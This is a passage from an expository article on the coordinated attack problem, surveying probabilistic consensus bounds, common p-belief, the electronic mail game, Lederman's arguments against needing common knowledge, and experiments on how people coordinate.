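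Fraigniaud and colleagues show that no algorithm does better. They treat the outcomes of a round as the edges of a ring, each weighted by its probability. Suppose A starts with 0 and B with 1. If A hears nothing, A must decide on 0, and if B hears nothing, B must decide on 1. The outcome "neither" joins these two states, so the generals disagree there, with probability *q*². The decision must also change somewhere on the other path between them, which goes through "only A's", "both" and "only B's". The least likely outcome on that path has probability *pq* or *p*², whichever is smaller. Adding this to *q*² gives a minimum probability of disagreement equal to the smaller of *q* and *p*² + *q*². Each further round replaces every edge with a smaller ring of the same kind, which multiplies the minimum by the same factor again.

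| Which messengers fail | Lowest possible risk after *R* rounds | Rounds needed for a risk of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| any the enemy chooses | 1/*R* | 100 |
| any he chooses, but one always arrives each round | 2/(3^*R* − 1) | 5 |
| each with probability 9/10 | 0.82^*R* | 24 |
| each with probability 1/2 | 1/2^*R* | 7 |
| each with probability 1/10 | 1/10^*R* | 2 |

The first two rows use the validity condition for coordinated attack and the others use the one for consensus, but random losses are much easier to deal with even under the stricter condition, the one for coordinated attack. Suppose a general in favour says so in every round, and attacks only after hearing the same from the other. They disagree only if both are in favour and exactly one of them hears nothing in all *R* rounds, which has probability 2*q*^*R*(1 − *q*^*R*). If half the messengers fail, eight rounds bring this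 below 1 per cent. An enemy who chooses his captures could defeat the rule every time by catching all of one general's messengers and none of the other's. Random losses can produce the same pattern, but it quickly becomes very unlikely as the number of rounds grows.

Fraigniaud and colleagues also calculate the risk in a single round when at least one messenger is known to have arrived. It is highest, at one third, when each messenger has an even chance of arriving. It falls to about 9 per cent if nine in ten arrive, and to about 5 per cent if only one in ten does. The risk is low when most messengers fail because, if one has arrived, the other has probably failed, and flipping works when exactly one arrives.

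With more than two participants, the best rules are harder to find. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (2026) studies groups in which each message reaches either everyone else or nobody. With three participants and one round, the better rule changes when two-thirds of messages arrive, instead of half as with two participants. Repeating the best one-round rule is also no longer the best way to use several rounds.

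To achieve these small risks, the generals must know something about how often messengers get through the valley. Suppose they expect most messengers to fail and so choose to flip, but nine in ten arrive. After one round they will disagree 82 per cent of the time, whereas the meeting point would have failed only 10 per cent of the time. The powers of *R* also require the losses to be independent. The bound of 1/*R* holds without either assumption.

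## Common belief with high probability and the electronic mail game

If the generals know that nine messengers in ten get through, A can be 90 per cent confident that the plan reached B, even though A does not know that it did. For generals willing to run a small risk, mutual confidence of this kind can replace common knowledge. Their level of confidence depends on how they exchange messages, and adding confirmations can leave them too unsure of each other to attack.

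### Belief with probability at least *p*

Give each possible outcome a probability, and suppose that both generals start from the same probabilities. Each general then rules out the outcomes outside their own cell and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1. A general *p-believes* an event if it then has probability at least *p*. From here on, *p* is a number between 0 and 1, and X and Y are events. In symbols, with P_i(ω) for general *i*'s cell as before,

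B_i^*p*(X) = {ω : Pr(X | P_i(ω)) ≥ *p*}.

X is *common p-belief* if everyone *p*-believes X, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes X, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet introduced this notion in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), along with an equivalent condition that doesn't require checking infinitely many levels of belief. An event is *p-evident* if everyone *p*-believes it whenever it occurs. X is common *p*-belief at an outcome if and only if the outcome belongs to some *p*-evident event throughout which everyone *p*-believes X.

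Kajii and Morris (1997) prove a general version of the test in *Common p-Belief*. Suppose Y is *p*-evident, meaning that everyone *p*-believes Y whenever it occurs, and suppose everyone also *p*-believes X whenever Y occurs. Then, whenever Y occurs, everyone *p*-believes whatever is true throughout Y, including that everyone *p*-believes X. This gives the second level of belief, and repeating the step gives the others. For the converse, Y can be the event that X is common *p*-belief. The levels of belief form a shrinking series of events because people know what they themselves believe. If a general assigns every event in a shrinking series a probability of at least *p*, the general also assigns their overlap at least *p*, so Y is *p*-evident.

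When *p* is 1 and every outcome has some probability, common *p*-belief is the same as common knowledge. Morris (1999) shows in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that below 1, definitions that agree for knowledge can differ. Take six equally likely outcomes, and let A's cells be {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and B's {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. Let X be {1, 2, 3} and *p* be 0.6. At outcome 3, A believes X, B believes that A believes X, A believes that B believes that A believes X, and so on through every such chain. But both believe X only at outcomes 1 and 3, and both believe that they both believe X only at 3. B gives outcome 3 a probability of only one third there, so they do not both believe that they both believe that they both believe X.

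The chains and the list differ because a person can give each of two events probability 0.6 without giving 0.6 to both happening. Morris constructs cases in which every chain of 99 per cent beliefs almost always holds, yet the event is never common 0.51-belief. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern studied a stricter variant in 1994, which requires people at each level to *p*-believe X and the lower levels jointly. This requirement makes little difference when *p* is high, since common 0.95-belief guarantees the stricter kind at 0.9.

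### One message and no reply

Suppose A sends the plan once and B doesn't reply. The message fails with a fixed probability *e*, whatever anyone does, whereas the 1/*R* bound assumes an enemy who chooses which messages to capture. There are three possible outcomes: N, in which A has no plan; 0, in which A's message fails; and 1, in which it arrives. A can't distinguish 0 from 1, and B can't distinguish N from 0, so A's information cells are {N} and {0, 1}, and B's are {N, 0} and {1}.

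At outcome 1, B is certain that the message arrived, and A believes this with probability 1 − *e*. So the event {1} is (1 − *e*)-evident, and by the test the arrival is common (1 − *e*)-belief whenever it happens. Morris and Shin (1996) make this calculation in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. If one message in ten fails, a single delivery gives the generals common 0.9-belief, even though A doesn't know the message arrived and so the arrival is not even first-level mutual knowledge. Three messengers with the same plan, each failing independently one time in ten, would raise the common belief to 0.999.

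### Confirmations without end

If the generals acknowledge every message, with no limit on how many can get through, the outcomes again form the chain N, 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Consider a general who has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either the message failed, which had probability *e*, or it arrived and the reply failed, which had probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The first is always more likely, because the second needs a success as well as a failure. The general therefore gives probability

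*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*)

to the message having failed. For *e* = 1/10 this is 10/19, or about 53 per cent. When the exchange ends, each general thinks it more likely than not that their own last message was the one that failed, and one of them is wrong.

This rules out common *p*-belief that A sent the plan for any *p* of 1/2 or more. Suppose A has a plan on half of all nights and some *p*-evident event Y passed the test. Y cannot contain N, because A knows at N that there is no plan. Y cannot contain 0 either, because B has heard nothing there and gives N a probability of 10/11. Let *n* be the lowest outcome in Y. The general who sent message *n* cannot tell *n* from *n* − 1, which is outside Y, and so gives Y a probability of only 9/19. This is less than *p*, which contradicts the assumption that Y is *p*-evident.

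From outcome 1 onwards, the generals have common 9/19-belief that A sent the plan, but no higher, even after a thousand deliveries. With one message and no reply, they had common 9/10-belief. More reliable messengers wouldn't restore that level, because the new level, (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*), stays below one half however small *e* is.

Morris points out that smaller cells can never reduce what a general knows, but they can reduce common *p*-belief. If both generals could disregard everything after the first message, A's cells would be {N} and {0, 1, 2, …}, B's would be {N, 0} and {1, 2, 3, …}, and whenever the plan arrived, its arrival would again be common 0.9-belief. Morris uses the term *weak common p-belief*, a notion from John Geanakoplos, for what people would commonly believe if they could ignore some of their information. This is enough for approximate versions of Aumann's theorem about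 people whose probabilities are common knowledge, but not for an attack, because a general who has noticed that no reply came cannot easily ignore it.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, studied what two self-interested players would do in this position. They play one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. The version here follows Morris and Shin, who make the players generals again, and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic short.

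A fair coin determines whether the enemy is unprepared (heads) or prepared (tails), and only A sees the result. On heads, A's computer automatically sends B's computer a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1/10 probability of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, then decides whether to attack.

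A player who stays in camp gets 0. If both attack an unprepared enemy, each gets 1. A player who attacks alone, or attacks a prepared enemy, gets −2.

| Outcome | Messages A's computer sent | Messages B's computer sent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (tails) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.0405 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03645 |

The players have the same cells as the generals in the handshake. We can work out what they do by starting at N and moving along the chain.

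1. At N, A knows that the enemy is prepared. Attacking would bring −2, so A stays in camp.
2. At N and 0, B has received nothing. B gives N a probability of 0.5/0.55 = 10/11. Attacking brings −2 at N and at most 1 at 0, so B can expect at most (10/11)(−2) + (1/11)(1) = −19/11. B stays in camp.
3. At 0 and 1, A's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. A gives outcome 0 a probability of 10/19, and B stays in camp there. Attacking therefore brings A at most (10/19)(−2) + (9/19)(1) = −11/19, and A stays in camp too.
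4. At 1 and 2, B has received one message. B gives outcome 1 a probability of 10/19, and A stays in camp there, so B faces the same −11/19 and also stays.

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the players never attack, however many messages pass. At outcome 1,000 they have level-1,000 mutual knowledge that the enemy is unprepared, yet both stay in camp and get 0 instead of the 1 each would get if both attacked. If the first message were certain to arrive, attacking together on heads would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Any positive chance of failure removes that equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* starts the same induction from probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 instead of a fair coin.

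Each step of the reasoning assumes that the other player has reasoned through the previous steps. Lederman rejects the assumption that players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Experimenters have tested how far people follow the reasoning.

The result resembles the impossibility theorem but has different premises. In the generals' problem, no protocol may ever allow a lone attack, so even a protocol that is almost certain to succeed counts as a failure. The players in the game accept risks. Either of them would attack an unprepared enemy if they thought the other was at least 2/3 likely to attack, since (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−2) = 0. They fail because their confidence never gets that high. The theorem also covers every scheme of messages the generals could choose, while the induction covers only the scheme that the players' computers follow, which the players cannot change. *Faulty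 Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic timing of messages and in some arrangements with more than two players, and that it may hold even if players can decide whether to communicate.

The induction also works only if, when no message arrives, B thinks the enemy is likely enough to be prepared that attacking is not worth the risk. Suppose the enemy is prepared on one night in a hundred, and one message in ten fails. If nothing arrives, B still thinks the enemy is about 91 per cent likely to be unprepared. B can then attack without any message, as long as A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared. If only one message in a hundred fails, B's odds after receiving nothing are roughly even, which is too poor to justify an attack, and the induction goes through. In this example, more reliable communication removes an equilibrium in which the players attack.

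### When near-common knowledge is enough

In Morris and Shin's account, players with a finite number of options need common *p*-belief for a high enough *p* to coordinate, and many levels of knowledge cannot replace it. They draw on a result like Monderer and Samet's about *strict* equilibria, in which each player would do strictly worse by acting differently. If such an equilibrium exists when the payoffs are common knowledge, then for some *p* below 1 it also exists when the payoffs are only common *p*-belief.

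In the generals' game the relevant *p* is 2/3. Suppose the generals attack whenever they give at least 2/3 probability to its being common 2/3-belief that the enemy is unprepared. Whenever it is, the other general believes so with at least that probability and attacks as well. So anyone who attacks under this rule has at least a 2/3 chance of company. (B becomes confident that the enemy is unprepared only on receiving a message, and is then certain of it.)

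One message without a reply gives common 0.9-belief, which is more than enough for a joint attack. A attacks after sending the message and has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. B attacks after receiving it and is sure to get 1. It is also an equilibrium for both generals to stay in camp whatever happens, so the message makes a joint attack reasonable but not inevitable.

Confirmations make coordination harder because there is no agreed last message. Suppose instead that B's computer confirms the plan and A's computer is set never to reply. B then expects silence and learns nothing from it, so B remains 90 per cent confident that the confirmation arrived. A can attack if it receives the confirmation, and B can attack if it receives the plan.

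| Messages | Highest common *p*-belief that the enemy is unprepared | Joint attacks possible in equilibrium, as a share of nights with an unprepared enemy |
|---|---|---|
| plan only | 9/10 | 90 per cent |
| plan and one confirmation | 9/10 | 81 per cent |
| confirmations without end | 9/19 | none |

With the confirmation, A no longer risks attacking alone, but B does, and the joint attack requires two messages to be delivered instead of one.

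Morris and Shin conclude that the paradox comes from "an artificial and foolish communication system". Anyone free to design the messages would choose better ones. But people often have to act on information whose form they did not choose, and Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that simple measurement errors can have the same effect as endless confirmations.

Kajii and Morris give an example with no messages. Two people each read a number on a circular scale, and each knows only that the other's reading lies within a small distance *d* of their own, with every position in that range equally likely. For any event that excludes some stretch of the scale, a person whose reading falls just inside the event's edge thinks the other's reading is about equally likely to fall inside or outside. To be 90 per cent sure that the other is inside, a person must be at least 0.8*d* from the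 edge. To be 90 per cent sure that the other is this sure, a person must be even further in. Each level of belief removes another strip from the event until nothing is left. So for small enough *d* the event is never common 0.9-belief, or common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half. If the two readings always matched exactly, the event would be common knowledge whenever it occurred.

### Orders given in advance

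Even with endless confirmations, the generals can do well if they obey orders fixed before the night begins. Morris and Shin consider generals who share a single payoff of 1 for a successful joint attack, −2 for any attack that fails, and 0 for no attack. The comparison below shows three sets of orders with the same coin and failure rate as before.

| A attacks if | B attacks if | Expected payoff |
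|---|---|---|
| the enemy is unprepared | in every case | −0.5 |
| the enemy is unprepared | at least one message arrives | 0.35 |
| at least one confirmation arrives | at least one message arrives | 0.315 |

The second set, which ignores the confirmations, is the best available. It produces a joint attack on 90 per cent of the nights when the enemy is unprepared. Morris and Shin think this resolves the paradox for anyone who cares about expected payoffs and can rely on the generals to follow instructions. Computers usually do follow instructions, so their designers can often manage without common *p*-belief. Morris and Shin add that designers still have reasons to study it, because they usually want a minimum standard of performance more than the best average, and often cannot calculate the best protocol.

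Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, distinguish the probability, before any message is sent, that the generals will act together from each general's confidence of this during the exchange. Under the best orders, one general attacks alone on 5 per cent of all nights, so the first probability is 95 per cent whether or not B's computer sends confirmations. Without confirmations, A is always at least 90 per cent confident of acting together with B, but if the computer does send them, A's confidence falls to 9/19 whenever none arrives.

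A's confidence could fall further. Suppose B also sent a messenger at a fixed hour to report whether the plan had arrived. On some nights A would learn that it had not, and A's orders would still be to attack, even though A would be certain of attacking alone. The probability calculated beforehand would remain 95 per cent. That probability is a good measure for judging a protocol over many nights, but it gives a general no reason to obey on such a night. Common *p*-belief concerns the generals' confidence when they act.

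### Why the generals might disobey

A general who is free to reconsider may refuse to carry out the best orders. If no confirmation comes, A expects a payoff of −11/19 from attacking and 0 from staying. According to Morris and Shin, this problem arises because the generals cannot commit in advance and because their interests differ, since each would rather the other attacked alone than do so himself. Removing either cause would solve the problem.

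Suppose instead that a lone attack gives both generals a payoff of −2. Staying in camp is then no longer safe, because the other general may be attacking. If no confirmation comes, A still expects −11/19 from attacking, but now expects (9/19)(−2) = −18/19 from staying, so A attacks. Under these payoffs, a general is willing to attack if the probability that the other attacks is at least 2/5. Even endless confirmations produce common 9/19-belief, which is enough for both to attack.

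Thresholds below one half have a special advantage. If the enemy is prepared with probability δ, and *p* is less than 1/2, then the probability that it is common *p*-belief that the enemy is unprepared is at least

1 − δ(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*),

whatever scheme of messages the generals use. Morris and Shin take this result from earlier work by Kajii and Morris. For *p* = 2/5 it comes to 1 − 3δ. If the enemy is prepared on one night in a hundred, generals who share their losses can therefore attack together on at least 97 per cent of nights, even with a very badly designed protocol. The result requires both generals to start from the same probabilities. No such guarantee exists for *p* of 1/2 or more, because the enemy can be almost certain to be unprepared without this ever being common 1/2-belief.

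Conflicting interests also matter when messages always arrive but take an uncertain time. Suppose, as with R2 and D2, that A's message is equally likely to reach B at once or *d* seconds later, and the generals have no common clock. Generals who simply follow orders can still attack within *d* seconds of each other. Now suppose each general loses 2 for every second of attacking alone and gains 1 for every second of attacking together. If B plans to attack *y* seconds after receiving the message, A does best to wait *y* + *d* seconds after sending it, because before then there is only an even chance that B has started. If A plans to attack *x* seconds after sending the message, B does best to wait *x* seconds after receiving it, for the same reason. Each general therefore wants to start second, but *x* cannot equal *y* + *d* while *y* equals *x*, so the only equilibrium is for neither to attack.

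### Choosing from a continuous range

Common *p*-belief can support coordination when the generals choose between attacking and staying in camp, but it may fail when people choose from a continuous range of actions. In Morris and Shin's example, set in peacetime, the generals meet every weekend somewhere on Main Street. Both prefer the open-air bar at one end (point 0) in dry weather and the indoor restaurant at the other end (point 1) in wet weather. They care most about being in the same place, and each general's payoff falls by the square of the distance between them. Dry and wet days are equally common. The general who lives in the town sees the weather, while the visitor has only a forecast that is right nine times in ten.

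When the forecast is right, the generals have common 0.9-belief about the weather. One might expect them to use it, at least roughly. But each general does best by going to the average of the places where the other might be. If the local general goes to *x*_dry or *x*_wet, and the visitor to *y*_dry or *y*_wet, then

*x*_dry = 0.9 *y*_dry + 0.1 *y*_wet and *x*_wet = 0.1 *y*_dry + 0.9 *y*_wet.

So the distance between the local general's two places is 0.8 times the distance between the visitor's two places. By the same reasoning, the visitor's distance is 0.8 times the local general's. Each distance is therefore 0.64 times itself, and must be zero. Each general goes to the same spot whatever the weather, even if the forecast is wrong only once in a million days.

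Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson proved in 1996 that any convention for choosing from a continuous range can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur. Morris and Shin suggest that this may help explain why actual conventions are so simple. For example, men could agree to wear jackets to dinner only when the temperature was below a certain figure, but when it was close to that figure, each would have to guess what the others' thermometers showed.

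## Whether rational people need common knowledge to coordinate

Suppose seventeen messages about attacking at dawn cross the valley during the night, and the generals still stay in camp because they lack common knowledge. Lederman doubts that their queen would accept this excuse. He sees a conflict between three claims, each of which looks right:

1. Rational generals attack only if they have common belief that both will attack.
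2. Messages that may fail to arrive never give them this common belief.
3. It can be rational to attack after a small number of messages, such as seventeen.

*Common belief* is defined like common knowledge, but with "believes" in place of "knows", so people can have common belief in something false. If rational generals need common belief to attack, and messages never provide it, then they stay in camp however many messages arrive, which contradicts the claim about seventeen messages.

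Fagin and colleagues are often quoted for their claim in *Reasoning About Knowledge* that common knowledge is "a prerequisite for day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement". Lederman thinks this is best read as a remark about the models in which they prove their theorems. But he thinks such remarks have led many people to believe that coordination in general depends on common knowledge.

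Lederman uses "rational" in an undemanding sense, in which an action is rational if it makes sense. This makes it harder to escape the conflict by calling generals who attack after seventeen messages irrational. People often coordinate after a few messages without being sure that the last one arrived, and a theory that implied they were all irrational would be a poor guide to what people do.

The reply that five or six messages do create common belief faces two objections. First, Lederman points out that a general might see exactly what the other doesn't know and attack anyway, reasoning, "He has had three messages. Any sensible person would attack after three, so he will, and so should I." Second, the reply would undercut a standard argument for the importance of common knowledge, which contrasts public announcements with ever more elaborate whispers. If seventeen messages were enough for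 common knowledge, a sufficiently elaborate whisper would be enough too.

Lederman therefore rejects the claim that rational generals need common belief.

### What the claim assumes

Lederman first proves the claim from three premises, to find out which one to give up.

- **Rationality.** A general attacks only if he believes that the other will attack.
- **Transparency.** A general who attacks believes that he is attacking.
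- **Common belief in both.** The generals have common belief that both of them are rational and transparent.

Suppose both generals attack. Because they are rational, each believes that the other is attacking, and because they are transparent, each believes that he himself is. So both believe that both are attacking, which is the first level of mutual belief. If both also believe that both are rational and transparent, each can apply this reasoning to the other, which gives the second level. Each further level of belief about the attack requires one more level of belief in the premises, so the generals need common belief in the premises to reach every level.

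Proposition 4, by contrast, starts from a protocol that guarantees a joint attack. Lederman finds this unnatural for generals who are still deciding what to do. Such a protocol would give them common belief that if one attacks, both will, but a general hesitates because he doesn't believe this.

Lederman then weakens the premise that the generals have common belief in their rationality, assuming only level-*n* mutual belief for some finite *n* and keeping everything else the same. However large *n* is, it no longer follows that they have common belief in the attack whenever they attack.

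### A general who may be a fanatic

To prove this, Lederman needs a case in which rational generals attack without common belief. His simplest model has six possible outcomes, linked in a chain. One can read them as the outcomes of a handshake in which A attacks after sending the plan, B attacks after receiving it, and at most four messages arrive.

| Outcome | Who attacks | Who attacks irrationally | Levels of mutual belief that both attack | Levels of mutual belief that both are rational |
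|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | nobody | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | A | A | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | both | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | both | nobody | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | both | nobody | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | both | nobody | 3 | 2 |

At outcomes 0 and 1, A attacks without knowing whether B has the plan, which makes A irrational by Lederman's definition. From outcome 2 onwards, A has B's acknowledgement and attacks for a good reason. At outcome 2, B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so B can't rule out that A is attacking irrationally. But A attacks either way, so B is right to attack too.

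At outcome 4, both generals are rational, each believes that the other is, and each believes that the other believes this. They attack without common belief that they will. A longer chain provides as many levels of mutual belief as one likes. At outcome 17, for example, the generals would have sixteen levels of mutual belief in the attack and fifteen in each other's rationality.

The links form an equivalence relation, so everyone in the model has only true beliefs and full introspection. The result therefore holds even for generals whose beliefs satisfy all the principles of S5.

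Lederman illustrates the model with a story. The generals have never met, and each thinks the other might be a fanatic who would attack whatever happened to his soldiers. Each also thinks the other might suspect him of the same. They exchange notes saying "I will attack only if I believe that you will". Once each has sent and received one note, they have two levels of mutual belief in their rationality but not three. In some versions of the story, they can then rationally attack, but they could not do so if they had common belief that neither was a fanatic.

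Only some doubts have this effect. Suspecting the other general of cowardice wouldn't, because a general who never attacks satisfies the rationality premise, so the theorem would still apply. The model also shows only that rational generals can attack, not that they must, since in the same handshake it would be just as rational for both to stay in camp whatever messages arrived.

One could try to restore the paradox by adding that the generals have common belief in their rationality. Lederman accepts that they could not then attack, but denies that this is paradoxical. He argues that the intuition about seventeen messages concerns what it could make sense for someone to do, not what people with this particular common belief could do.

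One could also block the proof by dropping a premise other than common belief in rationality. The proof tacitly assumes that the generals have common knowledge that each of them combines his beliefs, so that a general who believes *p* and believes *q* also believes "*p* and *q*". Lederman finds this a natural idealisation and prefers to keep it, but he is officially neutral about which assumption of common knowledge to reject.

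### Doubts about the other player

Lederman also analyzes the electronic mail game without assuming that the players have common certainty that both are rational. He gives each player two possible types, which differ in when they attack and whom they expect to face.

| Type | Attacks once their own computer has sent | Expects to face |
|---|---|---|
| reckless A | 1 message | bold B for certain |
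| cautious A | 2 messages | bold B (60 per cent) or cautious B (40 per cent) |
| bold B | 1 message | reckless A (60 per cent) or cautious A (40 per cent) |
| cautious B | 2 messages | cautious A for certain |

With the same payoffs and failure rate as before, only reckless A is irrational, attacking after one message despite an expected payoff of −11/19.

Suppose B is bold, and B's computer has received one message and confirmed it. A reckless A is certain to attack, and a cautious A attacks if the confirmation arrived, which has probability 9/19. Overall, the probability that A attacks is about 79 per cent. B needs a probability of only two-thirds, so B attacks, with an expected payoff of 7/19. A cautious A and a cautious B can then both attack after two messages.

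If both players are in fact cautious, each is rational and certain that the other is rational. They still attack together once each computer has sent two messages. Cautious A attacks partly because B may be bold, and a bold B would attack because A might be reckless, even though neither player is reckless.

Lederman thinks such doubts are perfectly rational. Decision theory is about what people should do given what they believe. It doesn't require them to be certain of the laws of physics, and he sees no more reason for it to require certainty that other people are rational. He compares assuming common knowledge of rationality to treating bodies as points in physics, which often gives the right predictions but doesn't show that bridges have no length.

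### Common knowledge for ideal people

Sbardolini (2024), in *Who’s afraid of common knowledge?*, divides the question in two. Ideally rational people can have common knowledge, and ordinary people can't.

The usual reason for doubting that people have common knowledge, that it involves infinitely many levels and human minds are finite, is weak because a finite mind can have infinitely many beliefs. As Lederman's *Common Knowledge* points out, someone who believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus also believes, for every positive whole number, that nobody has seen him exactly that many times.

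Sbardolini is more impressed by an argument from Lederman's "Uncommon Knowledge" (2018). Two people are looking at a sailboat with a mast three metres tall, and each can see the other looking. The fact that the mast is taller than one metre seems as public as anything could be. But if the mast looks three metres tall to one of them, then for all she knows it looks very slightly shorter to the other. If it does, then for all he knows it looks shorter still to her. Repeating this step enough times leads to a possibility in which the mast looks less than a metre tall, so they don't have common knowledge that it is taller than one metre.

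Several philosophers resist this conclusion. Daniel Greco thinks accepting it would force us to give up too many explanations in economics and linguistics. Richmond Thomason argues that people can have common knowledge, like ordinary knowledge, without ruling out possibilities that are irrelevant in the circumstances. Daniel Immerman argues that people sometimes know that things could not look a certain way to someone else, which would stop the chain. Sbardolini objects that Immerman's reply doesn't address a separate argument from Aumann's theorem. On that argument, if all public information were common knowledge, people who started from the same probabilities could never publicly disagree.

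Sbardolini accepts these arguments for ordinary people but not for ideally rational ones, who would not be ignorant of each other's minds and would not disagree in this way. Theories that use common knowledge are about these ideal people, so the theories can survive the sceptical arguments.

Sbardolini argues that idealizing people by giving them common knowledge is unlike idealizing a smooth table as a frictionless plane. As friction gets smaller, a sliding object travels further and further, so a frictionless plane is a good approximation of a smooth table. In the electronic mail game, adding levels of mutual knowledge never brings the players any closer to attacking, yet with common knowledge they can attack. Sbardolini compares this jump to the boiling of water, which physicists describe by pretending that the number of molecules is infinite. On this view, models with common knowledge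 explain how coordination is possible, but they don't predict what people do.

Using "rational" in two senses avoids the contradiction. Ideally rational generals need common belief, while ordinary generals can sensibly attack after seventeen messages. But this leaves the generals' own problem rather unclear, because people who were never ignorant of each other's minds would presumably know whether a message had arrived and wouldn't need acknowledgements.

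The jump is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on common certainty of rationality. Without that assumption, Lederman's cautious players attack after finitely many messages. Sbardolini knows the assumption can be dropped but sets that option aside, so the comparison with boiling water won't persuade anyone who shares Lederman's doubts about it.

### Accepting some risk

Halpern and Moses thought real generals could probably manage without a guarantee. If so, the requirement of common belief is too strong, and an attack after seventeen messages is a sensible gamble.

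This works well for generals who can choose to send one message without a reply, but less well for those who have already exchanged many acknowledgements, since the players of the electronic mail game accept risks and still never attack.

Lederman's theorem doesn't rely on a guarantee either. It assumes only that neither general will attack without believing that the other will too, and that this is common belief between them. Allowing some risk therefore removes the paradox only if the generals are also free to ignore the later messages, or if they have the kind of doubts about each other that Lederman describes.

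### Butchers and bakers

The remaining alternative is that people do acquire common knowledge from public events in daily life. The best-known experiments come from the psychologist Steven Pinker's group. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) paired participants as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher made hot dogs (Association for Psychological Science, *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*).

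Depending on the condition, a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to everyone, a messenger told both partners, or each partner found out separately. More people took the risk after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports a sample of 1,033 people across four experiments.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a category of its own, which allows them to coordinate. Lederman replies that the results fit a simpler explanation, that people respond to information being public. Information is public, in this informal sense, when it is out in the open, like a loud quarrel at the next table in a restaurant. The sceptics dispute whether this requires infinitely many levels of knowledge.

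Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025) applies common knowledge to money, power and much of everyday life. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) address a gap in the earlier experiments. They concede that a public event might trigger coordination directly, without anyone thinking about what others know, as a full moon triggers corals to spawn together, so they asked people what the characters in a story believed.

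In their first study, 60 participants read about events such as a car crash. In the public version, Edward and Sally are together when they see it. In another version, Sally hears from her roommate about the crash and about Edward's having seen it, but Edward doesn't know that she has heard. Participants rated how certain they were, out of 100, that Edward had various thoughts. For the public version the averages were:

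| Edward's thought | Average certainty |
|---|---|
| the crash happened | 87.7 |
| a thought with two levels of knowledge about knowledge | 76.2 |
| one with four levels | 74.1 |
| one with six levels | 72.5 |

The researchers also showed them a sentence with eighteen levels, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. In the public version 63 per cent said yes, compared with 23 per cent in the version with the roommate. In a second study, 57 people saw cartoons of two guards and a coffee spill. The eighteen-level sentence was accepted by 90 per cent when the guards openly saw the spill together, and by 18 per cent when each guard saw it from a hidden position.

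People seem to infer that a public event justifies any number of levels. They also make this inference where it isn't justified, since the correct figure for the hidden guards was zero. Huang noticed that De Freitas and Pinker had made a similar mistake when designing the second study, by crediting people with one level too many.

The studies didn't ask anyone to coordinate, so they don't show that thinking about these levels makes coordination possible. De Freitas and colleagues cite "Uncommon Knowledge" but don't answer its sailboat argument. They say that common knowledge is necessary for coordination, but in a footnote they extend the term to common *p*-belief, so their claim is much weaker than the one Lederman attacks.

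Public events can't help the generals, because nothing that happens in the valley is visible from both camps. If coordination depended on such events, seventeen messages would not be enough, and anyone who thought otherwise would be making the same mistake as the participants who misjudged the hidden guards.

### Mistaking finite levels for common knowledge

Some evidence suggests that people do make this mistake and lose money as a result. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020; revised November 2025) reports three experiments with 802 participants. They played a two-person game in which trying for the best result is safe only if a certain fact is common knowledge. The players can have many levels of mutual knowledge of the fact, but the rules prevent it from ever becoming common knowledge. Players who try for the best result and fail to match each other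 pay a large penalty.

Earlier experiments told participants how much each person knew, but participants in this game had to work it out. Even at quite low levels of shared knowledge, most played as though they had common knowledge, and they earned much less than they could have. They also said they were certain of coordinating, so many of them did not realize they were taking a risk.

Bolander and colleagues suggest that players either can't tell many levels of mutual knowledge from common knowledge or assume that their partner can't. The second explanation would fit Lederman's view, because it is sensible to act on a good guess about how one's partner thinks. But what the players said afterwards about being certain is some evidence for the first explanation, which would not fit his view.

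This matters because Lederman relies partly on what people do in experiments to show that attacking makes sense. He allows that some people attack because they haven't thought carefully about what the other knows, but doubts that this explains every attack. The results show that it explains more of them than he suggests. The general who sees the missing level and attacks anyway supports his case better, because that general isn't confused.

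### Currency attacks in the laboratory

In another experiment, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested how much difference common knowledge makes when people can learn from experience. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* uses a game based on currency speculation, in which an attack succeeds only if enough people join it. An earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona with 345 students, fifteen to a session.

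In each of 160 situations, a student chose between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option worth *Y* points. The risky option paid only if enough others chose it too. In most sessions, ten of the fifteen students had to choose it when *Y* was 40, but only five when *Y* was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw *Y*, and in the other 12 each student saw a private number within 10 points of *Y*. Students with private numbers were unsure what the others had seen, and so were also unsure what the others believed about everyone else's numbers.

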